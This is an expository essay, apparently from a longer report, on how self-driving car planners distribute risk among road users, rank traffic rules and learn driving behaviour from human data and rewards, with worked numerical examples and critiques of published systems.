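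The worst-off term has the largest scale because it doesn't multiply harm by a small probability. Suppose the worst collision possible under A has a harm of 0.30 and the worst under B has 0.32. With γ = 1, this difference of 0.02 outweighs B's earlier lead of 0.005, and the planner picks A. With γ = 4, the two values shrink to 0.0081 and 0.0105, and the planner picks B again. The choice of exponent therefore determines how close the car passes to the cyclist.

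Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich paper in a reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. A weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts, so their existence alone is not a fatal objection. But the moral trade-offs then depend mostly on the weights, and the ethical theories behind the terms give no guidance on what the weights should be.

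### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the self-driving car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

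Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner left the self-driving car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it significantly lowered the risk to other people, especially vulnerable road users. Those users still bore more risk than people in cars because the same collision hurts them more.

The simulated crashes give weaker support for the ethical planner, because vulnerable road users suffered similar harm under it and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch with the planner's risk estimates to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the planner's main benefit is still in its own risk estimates, which it was built to minimise.

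The test was also limited because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, although a cyclist who hears a car close behind may well swerve. Because of this, the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. They also compared complete planners, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from equality and how much from counting other people's risk at all.

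Outsiders can investigate this because the code is public. The code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, provides separate weight settings for the three planners. Rerunning all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, so a university could easily test other weights.

### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open because they think a social consensus of all road users should determine them, and they planned studies of what users prefer. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different settings and that users should have a choice. These aims conflict. If owners could set the equality weight to zero, cyclists would face the same problem as with the "ethical knob", since they have no say in the setting of the car that passes them.

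Manufacturers have the technical knowledge to choose the weights but little incentive to choose them fairly. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), firms are unlikely to comply with an ethical restriction that reduces their profits, because they are generally organised to satisfy their customers. A car that gives cyclists more room protects people who are not the firm's customers, while making the passenger's trip slower and sometimes less safe.

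Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who criticised the Munich planner, argue in a later book that the decision belongs to the public. Hölzer (2025) calls this "a hard pill to swallow" in *Enter Technico*, a review of that book. The idea is even harder to accept when the decision is about an exponent in a cost function, because few citizens could say whether γ should be 1 or 4. Many could say, however, whether a self-driving car should put cyclists in more danger than a human driver does.

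The European group's approach suggests that, after public debate, policymakers could set a required result, such as a lower ratio of harm to exposure for cyclists. Manufacturers would have to provide evidence that their cars achieve it, and engineers could choose whichever weights produced it. This would avoid the problem of equal weights, because the weights would not need a moral meaning of their own.

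Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, note that planners like the Munich one need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance. They instead trained a driving system by trial and error, using recordings of real traffic. They rewarded it for meeting ordinary driving goals and required it to keep its accumulated risk to everyone, measured much as in the Munich planner, below a set limit. They report less risk than with their baseline methods. However, the system estimated the probability of colliding with pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to their actual recorded paths, and a car on the road can't know those paths in advance. Somebody also has to choose the limit on accumulated risk.

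### The same risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection to existing planners, including the Munich one. A planner estimates risk from the information available to the self-driving car, but other people have different information. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car has measured the gap, and its estimate that the manoeuvre is safe may be correct, but the other driver sees a vehicle suddenly appear and can't tell what it will do next.

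Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision, one from the car's side and one from the other road user's side. The second depends on how uncertain the other person is about the car's movements, which the car has to estimate. The planner can then minimise one of three costs:

- the egoistic cost, which counts only the car's own risk
- the altruistic cost, which counts only the risk to others
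- the collective cost, which is the average of the two.

They tested the planners in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at lane merges, and 65 recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently protecting others much better than the collective planner.

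With the collective planner, the car covered only about 1 percent less distance at the T-junctions than with the egoistic planner, whereas the most cautious altruistic version covered 11 percent less. In one merging scenario, the collective planner made the car accelerate into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less certain of its movements, the car slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle.

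This is a good argument for counting both sides of a collision, but it shows less about fairness than the word "collective" suggests. The collective cost is a total with no term for equality, so it could still put most of the risk on one person. Tolksdorf and colleagues also go too far when they say that the Munich planner ignores differences between the two sides, because its harm estimate is much higher for a cyclist than for the people in the car that hits them. The planner does leave out the other person's uncertainty.

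The estimate of that uncertainty is the least well supported part of the new study. Models of what other road users expect from a car are still rudimentary, so the researchers set three levels of uncertainty by hand and applied the same level to everyone in a scene. An unpredictable car is dangerous largely because it startles people into braking or swerving, but the other vehicles in the simulations did not react, as in the Munich test. The reductions of 8 to 22 percent are therefore in an estimate of how risky the situation looks to others. This might lead to fewer crashes, but the simulations could not show whether it would.

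### Should people who create a risk bear more of it?

The approaches described so far treat a unit of risk as equally bad whoever bears it. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen argues that this is a mistake because it matters who created the danger.

Kauppinen compares two cases. In the first, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and the only way to miss them is to steer onto a footpath where one man is walking. In the second, the three are marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them off the closed course, and they have good reason to think the road is free of traffic. Kauppinen thinks the driver may steer towards the one man to save the runners but not the students, because the students made a choice that forced the risk on somebody, and it would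 be unfair for a stranger to bear it.

Under his account, people are liable to bear a risk if they:

- could have known that their action might create a dangerous situation
- could have done something else at a reasonable cost
- acted voluntarily.

Liability here means only that the driver would not wrong the students by letting the danger fall on them instead of on a bystander. It does not mean blame, and the students do not deserve to be hit. Liability comes in degrees, so a slight responsibility justifies only a slightly larger share of the risk.

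The Munich planner contains a rough version of this idea. It gives each road user a responsibility value *r* between 0 and just under 1 and subtracts that fraction of the person's risk from the total-risk term. The value must stay below 1 because the planner would otherwise leave that person's risk out of the total. Geisslinger and colleagues base the value partly on whether a person could have reached their position without breaking a traffic rule. They also consider the mass of the person's vehicle, so drivers of cars and trucks always carry a little responsibility, and who had room to avoid the collision, which usually makes the following driver responsible for a rear-end crash.

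The discount can change how a car passes a cyclist. Return to trajectories A and B, and let the equality term have a tenth of the weight of total risk. If the cyclist has obeyed the rules, A costs 0.0042 and B costs 0.0040, so the car gives the cyclist more room. If the cyclist has broken a rule and *r* is 0.5, A costs 0.0027 and B costs 0.0033, and the car passes close. (This calculation divides the discount by the number of road users, as the total-risk term does. The preprint's formula omits the division. Read literally, it would make the planner gain from endangering the cyclist, which Geisslinger and colleagues say it must never do.)

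They also offer a practical reason for the discount. Pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will always stop might step out in front of it whenever they like. A slightly less protective car seems a weak deterrent, though, because pedestrians can't see the value of *r* and the car will still brake if it can.

The bigger difficulty is telling the students from the marathon runners, because both groups are in the same place, moving in the same way, and have broken the same rule. Kauppinen accepts that this takes an understanding of other people's minds that self-driving cars will not have in the near future. Automation might then save lives overall but, in his view, not necessarily "the right lives". He thinks this moral drawback may be acceptable if such cases are rare and the safety benefit is large. He also suggests that humans might take over in places with many pedestrians. That isn't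 possible in a driverless taxi, and he expects that it would cause more accidents in total.

A planner that gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules would also give less protection to those who need it most. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and so was the girl in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old hardly meets Kauppinen's first condition, but a planner that only checks whether people are where traffic rules allow would treat her like a reckless adult. The European group instead recommends giving children more room and driving more slowly around them because they are unpredictable.

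Kauppinen argues that programmers should by default direct more of the risk to the car's own user, a conclusion that does not depend on knowing what anyone is thinking. He imagines a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control through freak circumstances and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or crash into a ravine with its user. The user has done nothing wrong but, unlike the sunbather, chose to travel in a heavy machine that might endanger others. A human driver might have some right to put their own survival first, but a programmer is a third party and does not have that excuse. Because the user's liability is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user and a one-in-five chance of endangering the sunbather.

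The German code similarly protects people who take no part in creating the risk, but it would hardly allow a lottery that might send the car towards the sunbather. The argument is also weaker for robotaxis than for private cars. The company that creates the danger and profits from it is not in the vehicle, so the extra risk falls on a passenger who only ordered a ride. A passenger who can't drive and has no bus to take may have had no reasonable alternative, in which case they would not be liable under Kauppinen's conditions.

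For ordinary driving, the argument supports the more modest claim that a car passing a cyclist should accept somewhat more risk to itself than it imposes on the cyclist. The planner can apply this rule without judging anyone's intentions, because it only has to recognise who is in a motor vehicle.

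## How can a car be given rules, and when may it break them?

Some engineers write rules for how a car should behave, instead of relying only on weights in a cost function, so that regulators and courts can read the rules and argue about them. But traffic rules conflict with each other and sometimes with safety, so the engineers must also decide which rule the car may break.

### Five duties and a following distance

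Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They wanted a standard that engineers could prove a planner meets, without first driving it for billions of miles. RSS formalises five duties:

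1. Do not hit the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first duty, the model imagines a bad case. The car ahead brakes hard, the car behind speeds up during its response time, and only then does it start to brake. The gap is safe if the car behind still stops in time. The smallest safe gap is

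*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*,

where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared and *B* is 8. If the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap in metres is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40. If it brakes at 6, the third term falls to 36.8 and the gap to about 22 metres.

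Choosing between 4 and 6 for *b* is a value judgement, because each figure favours different people. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,700 at the shorter one. But the rear car must brake at *b* or harder whenever the gap becomes too small, so the shorter gap requires stops that are rougher on its passengers and give the driver behind less time to react. The shorter gap also leaves less margin for error. If a car keeps a gap of 22 metres but can brake at only 4 because the road is wet, it hits the car ahead at about 12 metres per second (27 mph) in the case the formula covers.

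The braking figure for the front car involves a similar choice. If that car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a follower that kept 22 metres could hit it at 13 mph. Assuming ever harder braking would remove this danger, but at the extreme the follower would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for human drivers.

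### What "not to blame" guarantees

When a gap becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes a response. A following car, for example, must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car responds as prescribed, no two cars ever collide. Two cars can only collide after the distance between them has become unsafe, and from that moment the prescribed responses either restore a safe distance or stop the cars from closing on each other. The planner can work out the required response to each nearby car separately and then follow the strictest.

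If only one car follows the rules, the guarantee is much weaker. That car will never cause a collision, as the model defines causing one, but it may still be in many. For example, a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop them from hitting it. The fifth duty helps a little, because it requires a car to try to escape when another driver fails to respond, provided the escape doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

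The proof also assumes that the car has correctly located everyone around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately, mainly by requiring independent systems that can each detect an object. In Tempe, even a perfect rule about people in the road would have helped little, because Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path.

A car that only has to be "not to blame" can also drive less cautiously than most people expect of a careful driver. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out when the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If there isn't enough room, the car hits the pedestrian but is not responsible, so under RSS it may approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". A careful driver would probably slow down if the pedestrian were a small child.

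The fourth duty could require such caution when a parked car hides a child, one of the paper's examples. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that every hidden space contains the worst possible hazard, because cars would then drive far too defensively. The dispute after the crash in Santa Monica was also about how much risk a car should allow for behind a parked vehicle.

### Ranking the rules

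RSS is mainly about collisions, but a driver also has to reconcile many smaller rules about lanes, lines and speeds. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used to do this at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns an outcome a score for how badly the outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance.

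The way a rule scores violations determines what the car does when it can't comply. If a speed rule gives 1 for any speed above 45 km/h and 0 otherwise, a car that has already gone over the limit gains nothing by slowing down again. A better rule counts the seconds above the limit, or multiplies them by the excess speed. These two methods can rank violations differently. Four seconds at 60 km/h is a smaller violation than ten seconds at 50 km/h if only time counts, but a larger one if the excess counts too (4 × 15 = 60, against 10 × 5 = 50).

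The order of priority can be partial, so some pairs of rules have no ranking. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When two ranked rules conflict, the car therefore always breaks the lower-ranked one. If a car can't stop before an obstacle but can go around it across an empty lane, it crosses the double line, because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

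The cyclist from the earlier passing example makes a harder case, because a car that stays in its lane can leave only 0.6 metres of clearance. Suppose the rulebook asks for 1.5 metres, the centre line is solid and the opposite lane is empty:

| | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |

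Crossing the line is better than squeezing past if the clearance rule outranks the rule against crossing, and worse if the ranking is reversed. Censi and colleagues found the same reversal when their planner overtook a stationary vehicle. If neither rule outranks the other, the developer may choose.

However, staying behind a cyclist breaks neither rule. In the test with the stationary vehicle, the top rule was not to be blocked, but a cyclist only slows the car down. The car will cross the line to pass a cyclist only if avoiding delay ranks above staying within the line, and then even one second of delay justifies crossing. A sensible fix is to ignore, say, the first 30 seconds of any delay, but then the car's behaviour depends mostly on that number rather than on the ranking.

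The same thing happens with the collision rule at the top of the list. If the rule applies to even small probabilities of a crash, and staying behind is slightly safer than overtaking, the car will never overtake. A strict ranking therefore needs some level of risk below which the collision rule no longer applies, much like the ceiling on risk in the Munich planner.

### Blame before harm

One experiment by Censi and colleagues shows what can happen when a rulebook ranks fault above harm. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. One is driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is properly in the opposite lane. The researchers limited the car's braking so that a crash was unavoidable.

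When the planner treated all collisions as equally bad, it swerved away from the wrong-way driver and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When it ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way driver at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say this second version captures the idea behind RSS.

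There is a moral case for this ranking, since the driver in the opposite lane did nothing wrong, and Kauppinen would also direct risk towards whoever created it. But the ranking sets no limit on how much harm a car may accept to avoid being at fault, so the car would choose a fatal crash that was somebody else's fault over a minor one that was its own. A company also has a financial interest in avoiding blame, which is a good reason not to let it choose this ranking by itself.

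Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not decide such things. They think national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers could fill in the rest. The method suits this division of labour because a developer can rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom, and none of these steps can reverse a preference the regulator has already fixed.

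The public debate would have a lot to cover. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules for a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) reports that other researchers have translated parts of Germany's traffic regulations into formal logic. It also points out that rulebooks need explicit documentation at the design stage. An investigator will want to know why one rule outranks another, which the ranking alone doesn't explain.

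### Constraints and costs

Ranking rules is a compromise between two older ways of putting a rule into a planner. A hard constraint excludes every trajectory that breaks the rule, while a weighted cost adds a penalty for breaking it. In 2017 Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford linked this choice to moral theory, comparing a constraint to a duty that no other consideration may override and a cost to a consequence to be weighed against others.

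| The solid line is | Does the car cross it to avoid hitting a cyclist? | Does the car cross it to save time? |
|---|---|---|
| a hard constraint | No | No |
| a weighted cost | Yes, if the penalty for a collision is large enough | Yes, if the delay is long enough |
| a ranked rule | Yes, if the collision rule ranks higher | Only if delay ranks higher |

A weighted cost lets the planner trade a violation against other goals, such as saving time. If each metre over the line adds 10 penalty points and each second of delay adds half a point, crossing by 0.9 metres adds 9 points, so the car will cross if that saves more than 18 seconds. Many people would find that trade-off offensive if they saw it written down, although impatient drivers make similar ones every day.

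A hard constraint needs no penalty for breaking a rule, but it is too rigid for most traffic rules. If a car can miss a cyclist only by crossing a lane line, a planner with a hard constraint against crossing it can't avoid the cyclist. If two hard constraints conflict, no trajectory satisfies both, so the planner has no answer. Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as forbidden because a moving car has to do something, even when every option is bad.

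The best arrangement is probably a mixture of ranks and weights. Ranks suit safety and traffic law, because few people would accept a serious injury to avoid any number of crossed lines. Comfort, speed and smoothness are better weighted, since people will give up a little of one for a little of another. Developers can already combine the two methods in rulebooks by merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum.

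### Scoring a plan against people's reasons

Another approach leaves the planner's ordinary rules in place and checks whether the resulting drive still makes sense to the people it affects. It draws on "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned the idea into a supervisor that scores the car's behaviour from three points of view:

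- The **policymaker** wants cars to keep to their lane, so this score drops once the car crosses the centre line.
- The **cyclist** wants safety and comfort. This score drops when the car comes within 8 metres, and drops further once it has spent more than 5 seconds that close.
- The **driver** wants to arrive quickly, and this score drops after 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist.

Each score starts at 1, for full satisfaction, and decays towards 0 once the car passes the relevant limit. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor signals the planner to find a new trajectory.

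Suryana and colleagues tested this in one simulated scene, in which a car came up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the driver's fell to zero, and the cyclist's declined because the car stayed close behind. With the supervisor, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then moved into the opposite lane, overtook the cyclist, and reached the goal at 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the overtaking, but all three scores returned to 1 by the end.

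The supervisor only detects the conflict. The planner normally sets the penalty for entering a forbidden area so high that it treats the area much like an obstacle. To let the car cross the line, it lowers that penalty. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values, and that a fixed threshold can't determine whether oncoming traffic or a hill makes overtaking unsafe.

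The scores also contain hidden trade-offs. All of them decay at the same rate, 0.2 per metre or per second, so one metre over the centre line counts the same as one second of a driver's impatience. With these settings, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is nearly 1.8 metres over the line. The cyclist's safety score is about 0.23 if the car passes 0.6 metres away and 0.27 if it passes at 1.5 metres, so a frightening overtake scores almost the same as a comfortable one. The settings are adjustable, and Suryana and colleagues suggest learning the thresholds from human data.

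The framework's most useful feature may be its record. After a complaint, an investigator could see which score had dropped and when. In this test, the investigator would find that the car broke a traffic rule because its driver had become impatient.

### What the experts would allow

In the interviews about the double yellow line described earlier, Suryana and colleagues recorded both what the 18 specialists expected the car to do and what they thought it should do. Several expected it to stay behind the cyclist, because manufacturers program cars to obey the law. Only one, the legal specialist, said it *should* stay behind. Others thought it should overtake, and not only for the passenger's sake. They argued that a car close behind makes the cyclist nervous, that a queue of frustrated drivers is dangerous, and that a car that stays out of an empty lane looks stupid.

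The interviewers asked for predictions, so the views about what the car should do come only from those who volunteered them. Several specialists assumed that the person in the car would take the wheel and overtake. A robotaxi passenger can't do that, so a rule that is merely annoying in a private car could leave a robotaxi stuck.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience would interfere with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it should be limited and justified. The safety condition is difficult to meet because a car in the opposite lane is always in at least slightly more danger of a head-on crash. Even the specialist who would let cars depart from a posted speed limit for safety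 thought they should not copy local drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts.

### Should a car ever speed?

In 2018, the Law Commission in Britain asked whether an automated car should sometimes mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians, according to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018). For speeding, one option was to copy the tolerance that British police commonly apply, 10 percent of the limit plus 2 mph, which would let a car do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

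The argument for this is that cars are more predictable when they drive like the cars around them. Driving faster also shortens an overtake, from about 3.6 seconds at 30 mph to 2.8 at 35 mph in the passing example. But at the higher speed the car has 36 percent more energy if it hits somebody.

The tolerance is a poor basis for programming a fleet. Police leave a margin before they punish a driver, but that doesn't make the extra speed safe. A fleet that always used the margin would in effect have a higher speed limit. In a 15 mph school zone the formula would allow 18.5 mph, which is faster than Waymo's car was going when it hit the girl in Santa Monica. A brief exception to escape a specific danger, such as a truck drifting into the car's lane, is easier to justify. A rulebook can allow this by ranking the speed limit below the rule against collisions but above the rule about delay.

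### Who may authorise it

Some apparent rule-breaking is legal because the law includes explicit exceptions. One of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and therefore expected the car to do so. Such an exception is public, applies to everyone and gives engineers an exact rule to program. It can also be too narrow, and would not cover the cyclist in the passing example, who is travelling at 11 mph.

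Legislators can't list every emergency. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes Gerdes's work on this problem with Ford, whose corporate policy is to always follow the law. The project began with the questions of whether that policy applies to automated driving and when, if ever, breaking the law is ethical. It led to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-authored. His answer is to look to the social contract that drivers already have with each other, as set out in traffic laws and courts' interpretations of them.

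That is a sensible starting point, because negligence per se already allows excuses, and swerving over a line to avoid a child is a good one. A company has a weaker excuse when the violation is routine. A human driver decides on the spot to cross a line, but a company that programs its cars to cross after 30 seconds made the decision months earlier and had time to ask for permission.

Who may authorise a violation should depend on how foreseeable it is. Legislators or regulators should approve routine cases in advance, such as overtaking a slow cyclist across a solid line, and courts can judge emergencies afterwards. Passengers should not be able to authorise a violation just because they are late, since they would save time while others bore much of the risk. The company has a similar conflict of interest, because faster trips earn it more money.

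### Assertive robotaxis

RSS helps to distinguish assertive driving from illegal driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and notes that the boundary between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. A car that never made anyone else slow down could hardly merge in dense traffic, so RSS lets a car enter a gap even if the driver behind must brake, as long as that driver has enough time and space to do so.

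The space a car should leave when merging again depends on an assumption, this time about how quickly the driver behind will respond. With the earlier figures and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a robotaxi merging at 20 metres per second would have to leave 22 metres behind it if that driver responds in half a second, and 36 metres if the driver takes a full second. A company that programs its cars to use the smaller gap makes their trips faster by relying on the reflexes of other drivers, who never agreed to this. The practice may be legal, so a regulator who counted only traffic violations would miss it.

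More assertive robotaxis could still be an improvement. A hesitant car blocks traffic, prompts risky overtaking and may be harder for other road users to predict. But these problems justify assertiveness only in manoeuvres that other people can comfortably accommodate. They don't justify driving past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did before the recall. A child crossing in front of the bus may have no time to respond, and the only benefit to the passenger is a shorter wait.

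## Can a car learn ethical driving from people?

A rulebook lists the rules a car follows, and anyone who reads it can see which rule the car will break first. Many newer driving systems have no such list because their engineers train a large neural network on recordings of human driving instead. These "end-to-end" networks turn camera images and a route directly into motion, and most of them learn by imitating logs of human driving, according to *DriveZero* (2026). No line of code sets the gap that such a car leaves beside a cyclist, because the gap depends on a vast number of adjustable values inside the network.

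Drivers balance safety, the law, courtesy and the wish to arrive quickly without assigning a weight to each. A network that copied good drivers might learn this balance, which nobody has managed to write as a formula, but it might equally learn their bad habits.

### How NVIDIA and Waymo build their systems

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes in video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car will move right to avoid construction barriers, and then generates a trajectory of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action model. Each cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for the explanation.

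NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries to train and test the network on, and 700,000 video clips with written reasons attached. Larger AI models wrote most of the reasons, and people wrote the rest after discarding clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. NVIDIA then adjusted the network in a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out responses and receives a score for each.

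NVIDIA's product for carmakers runs Alpamayo alongside a conventional, safety-certified system for perception and planning. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this two-part design. It also says a 34-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, can serve as a teacher model for compact models that run inside the vehicle.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with two parts. The fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and the slower part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the slower part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo also trains large teacher models and compresses them into smaller ones that run in the car.

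Waymo's network, unlike a pure end-to-end one, also produces an explicit list of objects and a description of the road, which other software can check. A separate validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company argues that networks without such a layer risk failures that nobody can explain. Its vice president of onboard software made a similar case against rivals' designs in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The argument is a good one, even though Waymo has a commercial interest in making it.

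The layer may be less independent than it sounds, because Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it also uses reinforcement learning. The company's automated Critic, which looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, comes from the same underlying model as the driving software, so it may miss the kinds of hazards that model tends to miss.

Checks of this kind mainly stop a car from doing something illegal or physically dangerous. Several trajectories past a cyclist may satisfy every check, and the network's training then determines which one the car follows.

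### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded situations, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains. The network has no separate information about whether the driver did well.

Suppose 70 of every 100 drivers in the recordings leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of room and the other 30 leave 0.6 metres, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups. A network that minimises its average squared error will leave 1.23 metres, which none of the drivers chose. A network that samples from the whole range of human behaviour will pass at 0.6 metres about three times in ten. Similarly, if most of the recorded drivers do 34 mph in a 30 mph zone, the car will too, unless something outside the network stops it.

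The obvious remedy is to delete examples of bad driving from the training data. NVIDIA's annotators deleted some by hand, and the company also offers software to filter "undesirable behaviors and biases" out of data before training. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a first phase of training that uses only a curated set of good driving.

But somebody has to define good driving. If the company in this example deletes every pass closer than one metre, its cars will leave 1.5 metres. If it deletes only illegal passes, and the local law sets no minimum distance, all the close passes stay in the data. The filter is in effect a written rule about passing distance, but a regulator is unlikely to look for it in the data preparation.

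Filtering the recordings for careful driving also does little to prepare a car for emergencies. Careful drivers seldom have them, so the recordings contain few examples of how to handle one. For this reason, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes a second phase, in which reinforcement learning on rare and invented situations is meant to make the car safer than the people it copied.

### Rewards instead of examples

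Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of human driving. *DriveZero* describes a driving policy that learned from scratch by interacting with simulated traffic, and a camera-based system that learned from this policy instead of people. A car trained this way doesn't copy human drivers' close passes, but its engineers have to define good driving, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score.

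Companies and researchers often combine the two methods. *SimWAM* (2026) describes a model that first learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning then changed only a small set of added parameters in the part that produces the trajectory. Most of what that network learned about driving therefore came from human examples.

The reward in *Alpamayo-R1* is public, so outsiders can look for the values in it. Its trajectory component has three terms: the squared distance from the path the human took, a penalty for colliding, and a penalty for jerk. As published, the collision penalty is all or nothing and doesn't depend on what the car hits or how fast, so a slow bump against a barrier gets the same penalty as running over a cyclist. The Munich planner's harm estimate, which depends on speed and mass, would differ greatly between the two.

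Similarly, the distance term doesn't distinguish between passing closer to a cyclist than the human did and passing farther away. If the human left the cyclist 1.2 metres, trajectories that leave 0.7 and 1.7 metres are equally far from the human's. Neither collides, so they earn the same score if they are equally smooth. Anyone who wanted the car to prefer the wider pass would have to add a term for clearance and choose its weight.

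NVIDIA also rewarded the quality of the written explanation, as graded by another AI model, and its agreement with the trajectory. Adding the rewards one at a time to a small version of the model shows how much depends on them:

| Training | Average distance from the human path | Explanation score (0–5) | Explanation matches trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
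| + reward for good explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for matching the trajectory | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The safety reward cut close encounters by about 40 percent without any change to the network or the human recordings. Rewarding good explanations and nothing else improved the prose but made its descriptions of the car's actions less accurate.

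### Learning from comparisons

When a reward is hard to write down, engineers can ask people instead. Raters see two drives, A and B, and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give every drive a score *R* so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

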